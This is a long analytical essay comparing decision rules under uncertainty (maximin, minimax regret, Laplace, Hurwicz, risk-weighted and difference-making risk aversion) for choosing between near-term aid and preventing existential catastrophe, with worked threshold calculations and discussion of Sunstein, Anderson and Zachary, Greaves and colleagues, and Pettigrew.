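In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, which people can measure, from *uncertainty*, which they can't. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defines *Knightian uncertainty* as a situation in which someone can identify the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *ignorance*, she may not even know what the outcomes are. In *bounded uncertainty*, she knows only that a probability lies within some range, such as 1 to 5 per cent.

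Sunstein, a legal scholar, gives several reasons why the probability of an event may be unknown. The event may be new or unrepeatable. It may result from unpredictable interactions within a system, or depend on too many factors to identify in advance. Human extinction is unrepeatable, and the other two reasons apply to at least some of its possible causes.

Many economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, who followed Savage, thought we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer one from their choices. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet the dogs still face uncertainty. He also borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could probably be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in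 the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number. Nor would anyone act on a p that Savage's theorem derives from the planner's choices.

Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that knowing a range for the probability is often enough to make a decision. If the planner is sure that p lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100, she should fund prevention when L is above 10,000 and near-term work when L is below 100. She needs another method only for values of L in between. If she can't narrow p down at all, she can't use expected utility to choose, whatever the value of L.

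### Four rules applied to the table

Under *maximin*, the planner chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Chu and Halpern compare this to playing against an adversary who picks the worst state for whichever act she chooses. The worst outcome of N is 1 − L, in states A and C, and the worst outcome of X is −L, in state C. Since 1 − L is greater than −L, she chooses N for every value of L. Without state C, X prevents every possible catastrophe. Its worst outcome is then 0, and she chooses X whenever L exceeds 1.

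The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The *Hurwicz rule* scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with a weight of α on the best and 1 − α on the worst:

H(N) = α × 1 + (1 − α)(1 − L) = 1 − (1 − α)L

H(X) = α × 0 + (1 − α)(−L) = −(1 − α)L

N scores 1 more than X for every α and every L, because both its best and its worst outcomes are better by 1. If state C is removed, X scores 0, and the rule chooses X when L exceeds 1/(1 − α). An evenly balanced planner (α = 0.5) switches to X when L passes 2, and a very optimistic one (α = 0.999) when L passes 1,000. The second threshold is the same as the expected-utility threshold for p = 0.001, because 1 − α, the weight on the worst outcome, replaces p in the formula.

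The *Laplace rule*, also called the principle of insufficient reason, gives every state the same probability. With three states, N averages (3 − 2L)/3 and X averages −L/3, so X has the higher average when L exceeds 3. Without state C, the averages are (2 − L)/2 and 0, and the threshold is 2. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, since someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think they are equal. In the table, the rule amounts to raising p from 0.001 to a third.

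*Minimax regret* compares each act with the best act available in the same state. The difference in utility is the act's *regret*, and the planner chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. For L above 1, the regrets are:

| | State A | State B | State C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act N | L − 1 | 0 | 0 | L − 1 |
| Act X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

She chooses X when L − 1 is greater than 1, so the threshold for L is 2. Removing state C doesn't change this threshold, because X's regret is the same in state C as in state B.

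| Rule | Chooses X, with state C | Chooses X, without state C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Never | L > 1 |
| Hurwicz, weight α on the best outcome | Never | L > 1/(1 − α) |
| Laplace | L > 3 | L > 2 |
| Minimax regret | L > 2 | L > 2 |

These thresholds are far below the loss ratio of 800,000 from counting only people alive today. A planner who follows Laplace or minimax regret would fund prevention at that ratio. She would do the same at 10¹⁰ or 10²⁰, so the dispute about how many future people to count does not affect her choice. The two rules disagree only when L lies between 2 and 3. Jones's planner with nearly logarithmic utility has an L of about 2.9 when AI brings 10 per cent growth, so she would use the AI under Laplace and refrain under minimax regret.

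The case for minimax regret over maximin is that a state in which every option does badly shouldn't determine the choice by itself. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a disaster scenario of this kind. A planner who looks only at the worst cost will pick whichever option is slightly less bad in that scenario, even if this means giving up large benefits in all the others. State C has this effect in the table. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when choosing by the worst cost and 0.329 when using minimax regret.

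*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, calls minimax regret less conservative than maximin. That description fits this choice poorly. When the table includes state C, a planner who follows maximin never pays for prevention, while one who follows minimax regret nearly always does.

### Which rules need a cardinal scale

Maximin requires only a complete ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, so it works even when utilities aren't numbers, as Chu and Halpern point out. The four outcomes in the table keep the same order for every L above 1, so maximin has no threshold in that range.

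The other three rules need a cardinal scale, because regret is a difference between two utilities and the Laplace and Hurwicz rules take averages. If L rises from 1.5 to 4, a planner who follows Laplace or minimax regret switches from N to X. She can have a cardinal scale without knowing p, because the lottery that fixed L at 1/q used stated odds in an imaginary choice rather than an estimate of the real danger.

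A cardinal scale also matters for judging whether maximin is sensible. Sunstein compares an option that could yield 10 or −5 with one that could yield 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first. That seems a mistake if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large, but maximin looks much better if the lower difference is a matter of life and death. The economist David Kelsey has observed that someone who can only rank outcomes can't object to maximin in this way, because "large" and "small" differences have no meaning in a ranking.

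### How the list of states decides the answer

Bostrom remarked that maximin implies we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Nobody can rule out every cause of extinction, so extinction is the worst case whatever we do, and maximin favours the act that is best if extinction happens. The table that includes state C has the same structure, with the near-term programme in place of partying.

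One reply is that a permanent future of widespread, intense suffering would be worse than extinction. Suppose that X would prevent such a future and N would not, and that its utility is −M if the near-term harm also continues. The worst outcome of N is then 1 − M and the worst outcome of X is still −L, so maximin favours X if M is greater than L + 1.

This reply works only if X is certain to prevent the terrible future. If there is also a state in which that future happens despite X, X's worst outcome becomes −M and N is better again under maximin. Making the terrible future less likely doesn't change an act's ranking, because maximin doesn't use probabilities. To improve the worst outcome, the planner would have to find an act that makes that future less terrible or rules it out completely.

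Maximin's choice of N also depends on the relief arriving before the catastrophe in state C. If the relief would come too late, N and X both have a worst outcome of −L, so maximin ranks them equally. A common way to break such ties is to compare the second-worst outcomes. N's is also −L, in state A, while X's is 0, so under this tie-break the planner should fund prevention.

Minimax regret gives the same answer with and without state C, but adding a different state can change it. Suppose the planner adds a state D, in which X causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. For example, researchers study dangerous viruses to prevent pandemics, and a laboratory leak could start one. In state D, N has a utility of 1 and X has −L, so X's regret is L + 1. That is always more than N's largest regret of L − 1, so she chooses N however large L is. The other three rules also favour N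 once state D is included. Laplace does so because it now gives X the same chance of causing a catastrophe as of preventing one. Under expected utility, by contrast, a small chance that X backfires only raises the threshold.

Another problem with Laplace is that its answer changes when the planner describes the same possibilities in more detail. If she divides state A into five possible causes of catastrophe, five of the seven states favour X, and the threshold falls from 3 to 1.4. If she instead divides state B into five kinds of safe future, the threshold rises to 7. Maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret avoid this problem because duplicating a state doesn't change the best outcome, the worst outcome or the largest regret.

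Britain's electricity planning is a real case in which the answer depends on the list of scenarios. The system operator, National Grid ESO, uses minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter. In its 2015 report, it weighed the cost of new capacity, £49,000 per megawatt, against the cost of blackouts, £17,000 per megawatt-hour of unmet demand, across 19 scenarios, five of them major ones. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios, both from the minor group, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed a good deal without affecting it, provided none became more extreme than those two.

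They also proved that, under fairly general conditions, if a planner has n quantities to set and each can vary continuously, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. If the planner sets only one quantity, such as capacity, at most two scenarios determine it. They conclude that minimax largely replaces the difficulty of choosing probabilities with the difficulty of choosing extreme scenarios. A government panel of technical experts raised a similar concern in 2021.

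Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, trace the problem to the assumption that a state is either possible or impossible. Decision theory gives no guidance on where to draw that line. If the planner's list of possible states is too short, some acts will wrongly look dominated. In the table, for example, leaving out state A makes X worse than N in every remaining state. A list that is too long will lead the planner to keep considering acts that could have been discarded.

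They propose giving each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1 and multiplying the regret in that state by it. Memberships differ from probabilities in that they needn't add up to one, so the planner can change one without adjusting the rest. If state A has a membership of m and the other two states have full membership, N's largest weighted regret is m(L − 1) and X's is 1. She funds prevention when

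L > 1 + 1/m.

The threshold is 2 with full membership, as before, and 1,001 with a membership of 0.001. The method also reduces the effect of state D. With memberships of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for D and 1 for B and C, the planner chooses X when L exceeds 3. If D had full membership instead, she would never choose X.

Weighting utilities by membership doesn't fix maximin. If every utility is positive, multiplying a utility by a membership of zero makes it the lowest number in the table, so an impossible state becomes the worst case for every act. With the other rules, the planner still has to choose the memberships. A planner who can't say whether p is one in 1,000 or one in a million may find it no easier to say whether state A has a membership of 0.001 or 0.5. Dominitz and Manski accept that the choice is subjective and suggest research on whether decision makers find the idea useful.

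Dominitz and Manski also discuss a *residual state*, meaning "none of the above", for possibilities nobody has thought of. It seems especially relevant to existential risk, because a planner in 1900 would not have listed nuclear war or engineered pandemics. To use the residual state, a planner has to say something about how well each act would do in it, and they suggest setting limits on the possible utilities. For extinction, those limits would have to be very wide, so the largest regret could easily occur in the residual state.

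### Options that change the choice without being chosen

Minimax regret also depends on which acts are available. Let L be 10, and add an act Z that does very well if there is no threat and terribly otherwise:

| | State A | State B | State C | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act N | −9 | 1 | −9 | 9 | 19 |
| Act X | 0 | 0 | −10 | 1 | 20 |
| Act Z | −30 | 20 | −30 | – | 30 |

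Without Z, the planner chooses X. When Z is available, N falls short of the best result in state B by 19 and X by 20. These are now their largest regrets, and Z's largest regret is greater still, so she chooses N. Adding Z, which she doesn't choose, has reversed her choice between N and X, although neither option has changed.

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitably designed alternative can make that option the minimax-regret choice. In the table, Z has to yield more than L − 1 in state B, so this is harder to do when L is large. They warn that firms could exploit the effect when a planner chooses between rival projects. In one of their examples, whether project X goes ahead depends on whether project Z is on the list, even though Z is never selected.

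Minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third. Anderson and Zachary show that, under mild conditions, any rule based on regret that respects this principle is equivalent to maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. So a planner who uses regret can't both avoid probabilities and ignore irrelevant options. Comparing the options two at a time doesn't help, because minimax regret can then rank y above x, z above y, and x above z.

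Supporters of the rule can answer that regret is about missed opportunities, so it should depend on what those opportunities were. The economist Jörg Stoye has given a set of axioms, including weaker forms of independence, that only minimax regret satisfies. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, point out one such form. Adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state never affects anyone's regret, because the added option is not the best in any state. People don't always meet even this standard. In an experiment Gulko and Leung describe, 36 per cent of participants gave up $6 for a good pen. In another group, which was also offered an unattractive pen, 46 per cent chose the good one.

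A foundation that used minimax regret could also fund a different set of programmes depending on whether it made one decision or several. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects. For each, going ahead has a regret of 3 in one scenario, and not going ahead has a regret of 4 in the other. A planner who considers the projects separately approves both, since the largest regret is 3 if she goes ahead and 4 if she doesn't. If she considers them together, the largest regret is 6 for doing both, 8 for doing neither and 4 for doing one, so she approves only one.

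Maximin, Hurwicz and Laplace score each act separately, so adding Z can't change how they rank N and X. Z itself scores highest under Hurwicz if α is above about 0.53.

### Maximin as a principle of precaution

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin as a rule for special circumstances. As Sunstein quotes him, it is plausible when three conditions hold:

- The person choosing can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
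- She cares "very little, if anything" for what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The alternatives she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, used these conditions to build a version of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that we should act against a serious threat before anyone has proved that it will happen. In his example, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown and the extra $50 hardly matters, choosing A looks foolhardy. Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the threat must be realistic. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops were reasonable candidates for the principle. On climate change, he argued that the costs of stabilising emissions are large but manageable, so society would lose little that it cares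 about.

The table fits these conditions badly. The second condition fails if the near-term programme would save 10,000 lives, because nobody should be nearly indifferent to that. Maximin guarantees an acceptable minimum only if state C is impossible, because with state C included, every available act has an outcome she could hardly accept. The table would fit better if the near-term benefit were a minor convenience and X were sure to work, but then most other rules would also favour X.

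Sunstein raises this as an objection to the whole approach. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, it obviously should, and it doesn't need a special rule to justify doing so. In real disputes, precautions are expensive and create their own dangers. A rapid cut in emissions could raise energy prices and increase poverty. Eliminating the worst case from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He thinks the old examples of modified crops and nuclear power look badly out of date, which should make people careful about applying such arguments to new technologies.

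Another objection is that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Critics doubt that anyone would give up a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth to avoid a 0.0001 per cent chance of disaster. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes probabilities in a problem that has none. The objection does have force under bounded uncertainty, where a planner may know that every probability in the range for disaster is small.

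His most practical argument is that maximin could exhaust a society's budget. A society might face 20 hazards with possible catastrophic outcomes and unknown probabilities, and another 20 that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Under maximin, it should spend heavily on the first group, and it might run out of money after dealing with a single hazard, leaving nothing for harms that are nearly certain.

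Even so, he doesn't reject maximin. He suggests that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both roughly without probabilities, provided they can say how much worse one outcome is than another. When one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and its benefits aren't much greater, maximin is a sensible guide. If the worst cases are similar and one option could bring enormous benefits, he would consider *maximax*, which picks the option with the best possible outcome. Maximin would support banning a new technology that might gain $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, but he thinks regulators could reasonably refuse to ban it.

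He therefore supports a moderate form of what he calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, for AI as well as for pandemics and climate change. He admits that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. Comparing existential risk with near-term harm is probably one of them, because the worst case is far worse than any other outcome, but the planner would also lose a great deal by concentrating on preventing it.

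### Climate policy by minimax regret

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) carry out a full minimax-regret analysis in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*. They wanted to choose a path for cutting emissions without deciding which climate model is right or how heavily to discount the future. They combined six climate models, which differ in how much warming they predict from the same emissions, with seven discount rates from 1 to 7 per cent a year, and treated the 42 combinations as the possible states of the world.

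For each combination, they calculated the emissions path that minimises the total cost of cutting emissions and of climate damage. These 42 paths and a policy of doing nothing made 43 options. An option's regret in a given state is its discounted cost minus that of the best path for that state. They chose the option whose largest regret across the states was smallest, and repeated the exercise for nine combinations of assumptions about damage and the price of cutting emissions.

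In all nine cases, the chosen policy was designed for a discount rate of 2 per cent and for one of the three models with the most warming. In seven of them, it kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most pessimistic of the six models was correct. With no cuts, warming in one middle case would eventually reach 14.7°C.

A planner who wants to avoid large mistakes will tend to choose a low discount rate, because the largest possible mistakes occur when the right rate is low. In an example with mid-range values, doing nothing about climate change costs 0.79 per cent of the discounted value of future world output at a rate of 5 per cent, and 42 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

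The result depends on the list of states in the way Anderson and Zachary describe. DeCanio and colleagues left out a discount rate of zero because their equations have no solution at that rate. Manski, who worked on the climate study, later wrote with Dominitz that there is no reason to think any of the six climate models is exactly right. In the study, damage grows with the square of the temperature and there is no state in which warming ends civilisation, so the study compares only degrees of recoverable harm.

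DeCanio and colleagues' treatment of ethical disagreement is more relevant to existential risk. The discount rate depends partly on how much weight to give later generations, which no observation will settle. They treat each rate as a possible state anyway, and argue that people who disagree about the rate might accept the minimax-regret policy because it limits how far the outcome can fall short of the best available one by anyone's standards.

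A planner could treat disagreement about L in the same way. Suppose some citizens put L at 500 and others at 10 billion, measured in units of the near-term gain. N's largest regret is then almost 10 billion and X's is 1, so she funds prevention even if only a handful of citizens hold the higher figure. In the climate study, the rule chose a rate of 2 per cent rather than the lowest rate, 1 per cent. But when values of L differ by a factor of 20 million, the people with the lower figure have almost no influence on the result, so they have little reason to accept it as a compromise.

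## Does aversion to risk favour preventing catastrophe or reducing certain harms?

A planner who finds maximin too extreme can keep the probabilities and still give bad outcomes extra weight. This kind of caution might seem to support either choice, depending on what the planner wants to avoid. Some planners want to avoid a terrible future, whoever causes or prevents it, which is a reason to work on preventing extinction, the worst outcome in the table. Others want to avoid spending their own money on something that makes no difference, and they fund malaria programmes because a donation towards preventing extinction will almost certainly achieve nothing.

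### Caution in the utilities and caution in the rule

Someone may turn down a gamble with a higher average payoff because her utility function is curved, as in Jones's model. Or each unit of the payoff may be worth the same to her, but her decision rule may give more weight to the worse outcomes.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who enjoys every new species as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but Pettigrew thinks it is rational for her to choose the first. The curvature of her utility function can't explain this choice, because she values each new species equally. A donor could likewise believe that the hundredth life she saves matters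 as much as the first, and still prefer saving 49 people for certain to an even chance of saving 100 or none.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility* to allow for such choices. The planner ranks an act's outcomes from worst to best, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and calculates

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

She starts with the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a transformed probability of getting it. The *risk function* r does the transforming and expresses her attitude to risk. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only a quarter, so the second reserve is worth 25 birds to Sheila. If r(x) = xᵏ, she prefers the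 certain 49 birds when k is above 1.03.

The formula also fits Allais's paradox, which no utility function can explain under expected utility theory. If r(x) = x^1.3 and every dollar is worth the same, the certain $2,400 beats the gamble, which scores about 2,393. Once the 66 chances pay nothing in both options, the gamble scores 592 and the alternative 590, so the same person now prefers the gamble.

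### Risk-weighted utility in the table

Each act in the decision table leads either to a catastrophe or to safety. The planner avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.989 if she chooses N and 0.990 if she chooses X. With r(x) = x²,

REU(N) = (1 − L) + 0.989² × L = 1 − 0.021879L

REU(X) = −L + 0.990² × L = −0.0199L

REU(X) − REU(N) = 0.001979L − 1

The break-even loss ratio is therefore about 505, compared with 1,000 under expected utility. X raises the chance of safety by 0.001, but x² rises almost twice as fast as x when x is close to 1, so this increase counts as nearly 0.002.

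The curve is much flatter when x is small. The extra weight therefore disappears if humanity is likely to die out whatever the planner does:

| Probability of catastrophe regardless, P(C) | X wins when L exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 505 |
| 0.1 | 556 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 |
| 0.9 | 5,025 |

The threshold passes 1,000 when P(C) reaches 0.4995. Beyond that point, survival is the lucky outcome, so a risk-averse planner gives it less weight and prefers the near-term gain, which she gets in every state. Someone who ignores the tails of the distribution may instead favour prevention again when P(C) is high.

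For r(x) = x³, the threshold in the original table is 340, and for r(x) = xᵏ with any k above 1, it can't fall below 1/(kp). Moderate risk aversion therefore changes the threshold by a factor of two or three if the danger is small, whereas disagreements about future population change L by many orders of magnitude.

*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) summarises a 2019 lecture in which Buchak used her theory to compare charitable causes. She argued that we should try to lower the chance of extinction rather than improve the health of people alive now, but that we should improve their health rather than raise the chance of a wonderful long-term future.

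The formula explains the difference. Suppose a programme raises the chance of a wonderful future, worth L more than an ordinary one, from 0.010 to 0.011. With r(x) = x², this adds (0.011² − 0.010²)L, or 0.000021L. L must therefore exceed about 47,600 for the programme to beat the certain gain of 1, compared with 1,000 under expected utility.

The distinction is less clear for anyone who wants to prevent extinction mainly because humanity might fill the galaxy. If humanity has a 0.01 per cent chance of doing so given that it survives, x² reduces that outcome's contribution to the value of prevention about 5,000-fold. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even this small chance adds at least 10³² expected lives, so the reduction would matter little to someone who accepts their figures.

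### Aversion to making no difference

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Evie, with $1,000 to give. She thinks that preventing extinction has by far the highest expected value, but that her donation has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of deciding whether humanity survives. Many people in her position would prefer to fund global health, and give risk aversion as their reason. The paper points out that this reason works only if Evie is averse to risk in the difference that *she* makes, which it calls *difference-making risk aversion*.

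To apply it, the planner has to compare each act with doing nothing:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of doing nothing | −L | 0 | −L |
| Difference made by N | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference made by X | L | 0 | 0 |

N is certain to make a difference of 1, and X has a probability of 0.001 of making a difference of L. With r(x) = x², N scores 1 and X scores 0.001² × L. The same risk function that lowered the break-even loss ratio to 505 now gives a ratio of 1,000,000. At L = 800,000, the figure from counting only present people, the planner would therefore fund the near-term programme. If p were one in a million, L would have to exceed a trillion for X to be preferred.

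This result doesn't require Buchak's theory. A planner who maximises the expected square root of the difference she makes compares 0.001 × √L with 1, so her threshold is also a million.

People also give risk aversion as a reason to split donations. If two health charities each have an even chance of doing no good, and the chances are independent, dividing the money between them lowers the chance of achieving nothing from 50 to 25 per cent. But this reasoning may not carry over to N and X. Suppose half the budget buys half the near-term gain or half the probability of preventing a catastrophe. When L is a million, spending everything on either N or X scores 1, but an even split scores only 0.5 + 0.0005² × 1,000,000 = 0.75, because halving the small probability cuts its weight to a quarter.

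The answer also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose a foundation already funds X and measures any change against that. Moving the money to N would then make a difference of 1 − L in state A and 1 in the other two states. With the same risk function, N scores 1 − 0.001999L and X scores 0, so the foundation should stay with prevention whenever L exceeds about 500. Two foundations with the same beliefs, values and attitudes to risk could have thresholds that differ 2,000-fold because they started from different programmes. Greaves and colleagues allow a "do nothing" baseline for the sake of argument, but note that difference-making preferences face a serious problem if no such baseline has moral significance.

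### When the probability itself is uncertain

*Ambiguity aversion* is extra caution about uncertain probabilities. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on a draw from the first urn, whichever colour wins.

Greaves and colleagues use a model in which a person considers a range of probabilities and calculates an act's expected utility for each. She then gives a weight of α to the lowest result and 1 − α to the highest. If α is 1, she considers only the lowest result, and if α is above 0.5, she is ambiguity-averse.

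Suppose α = 1 and the planner knows only that p lies between 0 and 0.002. If she judges options by the state of the world, the lowest expected utility of N is 1 − 0.012L, when p is 0.002. The expected utility of X is −0.01L whatever p is, so she funds prevention when L exceeds 500. If she judges options by the difference she makes, N gives 1 for certain, but X gives nothing when p is 0, so she does not fund prevention, however large L is.

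| Attitude | X wins, judging the state of the world | X wins, judging the difference made |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, p = 0.001 | L > 1,000 | L > 1,000 |
| Risk aversion, r(x) = x² | L > 505 | L > 1,000,000 |
| Ambiguity aversion, α = 0.75 | L > 667 | L > 2,000 |
| Ambiguity aversion, α = 1 | L > 500 | Never |

Field trials provide good evidence about bednets, whereas estimates for most programmes to prevent extinction, with the exception of asteroid detection, rely far more on guesswork. A planner who dislikes ambiguity in her own impact will therefore tend to favour near-term work. But Greaves and colleagues point out that the total risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to think that trying to lower it makes the future more ambiguous. They also note that bednets have very uncertain effects on the far future.

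The threshold of 500 is based on a fixed P(C) of 0.01. The planner might instead consider two theories. In the first, P(C) is 0.01 and p is 0.002. In the second, P(C) is 0.1 and nothing she can do would help, so p is 0. Both acts have their lowest expected utility under the second theory, 1 − 0.1L for N and −0.1L for X. With α = 1, she therefore chooses N for every L, even when she judges the state of the world. State C leads to N under maximin for the same reason.

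### Can wanting to make a difference be impartial?

Greaves and colleagues define pure benevolence as preferring one act to another exactly when it is better. Wanting to make a difference can conflict with this. For example, Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a drowning child because she wants to be the rescuer, although a passer-by is better placed to do it. Greaves and colleagues set such cases aside and consider people who compare the whole outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Someone who maximises the *expected* difference in this sense chooses the same acts as someone who maximises expected value, but someone who is risk-averse about the difference she makes can make choices that conflict with pure benevolence.

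Their main argument uses a coin toss, where the numbers measure how good the world is:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option G | 20 | 10 |
| Option H | 10 | 20 + x |

For any positive x, H is better for the world. Both options have an even chance of leaving it at 10, but H's better outcome is 20 + x and G's is 20. G makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, while H makes a difference of either 0 or 20 + x. If the donor applies r(p) = p² to the difference she makes, G scores 10 and H scores a quarter of 20 + x, so she chooses G for any x below 20. She violates stochastic dominance, the weak principle on which Tarsney relies, merely because G helps more when the coin lands heads and things would have gone well anyway.

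Choosing N in the decision table doesn't by itself violate this principle. But if the planner is uncertain enough about the rest of the universe for X to dominate, an aversion to making no difference could still lead her to choose N.

The second argument concerns groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed, but nobody knows which. If each judges the difference their own choice makes using the risk function r(p) = p², the risky project scores 1 and the safe one scores 2 − x, so both choose safety whenever x is below 1. Together they then do the equivalent of saving 4 − 2x lives, whereas they would have saved four for certain if both had chosen the risky project.

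Funders of prevention may be in a similar position. The ten planners' prevention programmes each have a p of 0.001 and succeed in different states of the world. Acting separately, each planner needs L to exceed a million to choose prevention. A single foundation that controlled all ten budgets would compare a 0.01 chance of L with a certain gain of 10, so it would need L to exceed only 100,000. If the planners are averse to risk in what they achieve together, they can avoid the problem within their own group. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the relevant group should be those ten people rather than everyone.

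A defender might reply that benevolent people also fail to coordinate for other reasons. For example, two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrongly where the other would go. Greaves and colleagues answer that false beliefs cause that failure, whereas Rio and Renzo make no mistake about the facts. Greaves and colleagues prove that a group whose members maximise expected utility and share both probabilities and utilities always has an equilibrium that no other combination of choices would beat in every state.

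They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. Two people who care only about total lives saved can also end up with a worse result in every state if one is more risk-averse than the other. The coin example is harder to answer because it involves a single person.

Ambiguity aversion does not lead to a matching violation of dominance, but the collective problem remains. Suppose Bussaba wins if a black ball is drawn and Rochana wins if a red one is. A win saves 10 lives if they bet on the urn with known proportions and 10.5 if they bet on the urn with unknown proportions. If both choose the unknown urn, they are sure to save 10.5 lives. But if each thinks the chance of winning with that urn is between 40 and 60 per cent, and α is above 0.62, both choose the known urn and save 10.

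Greaves and colleagues don't rule out caring about one's own impact. A donor may want her life to be meaningful, which is a different aim from benevolence. That aim could justify a private donation to a malaria charity, but it is a weak reason for a planner to divide public money in the same way.

### Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction

In the table, risk aversion about the state of the world favours prevention because no outcome is worse than extinction. Pettigrew's model includes a worse possible outcome, in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery. A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. One unit of utility is a year of extremely happy human life.

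| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing | Weight with r(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Either donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected utility, while saving 100 children from a fatal illness adds about 7,000 years of life.

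A risk function of x^1.5 reverses this. It represents what Pettigrew considers moderate risk aversion: someone with this attitude would rather see 36 new birds for certain than take an even chance of 100 or none. The happy future is 100 times more probable than the miserable one, but the miserable one now gets nearly five times as much weight. Giving to the Happy Future Fund lowers risk-weighted utility by about 8.9 million units, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. If saving the children adds 7,000 units in every future, it ranks second, ahead of preventing extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to think the conclusion refutes the longtermist's values or consequentialism, and he remains agnostic about what we should infer.

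When the best and worst futures are equally extreme, the Quiet End Foundation wins roughly when the probability of the happy future, raised to the power k, is less than the probability of the miserable one. Here that means 10⁻⁵ᵏ < 10⁻⁷, or k > 1.4. The value of the mediocre future moves the exact figure to 1.41. The probability of extinction doesn't appear in this condition, and Pettigrew finds that for k of 1.5 or more his result holds whatever that probability is. Other assumptions matter much more:

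- *The chance of misery.* At k = 1.5, the long miserable future must have a probability above about one in 24 million. If its probability were one in a billion, the Happy Future Fund would win for every k up to 200.
- *How bad misery is.* At k = 1.5, the ranking reverses if the happy future is about 2.9 times as good as the miserable one is bad. Pettigrew puts this figure at 2.5. At k = 2 it is about 900.
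- *What the donation does.* If both charities also make good futures more likely relative to the miserable one, the Happy Future Fund soon wins at k = 1.5, but it needs a much larger improvement at k = 2.

In Pettigrew's earlier draft, the Happy Future Fund adds only three times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one, although the happy future starts out 1,000 times more likely. With those numbers, the Quiet End Foundation already beats the Happy Future Fund when k is about 1.04.

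### Whose attitude to risk should count?

A planner who is neutral about risk could ignore this argument unless she has to adopt other people's caution. Pettigrew argues that she must, using the example of eight roped climbers in bad weather. If their leader goes on and falls, everyone will be badly injured. All eight agree on the odds and how much they value the summit, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. The leader can't consult the others, and Pettigrew thinks she should descend.

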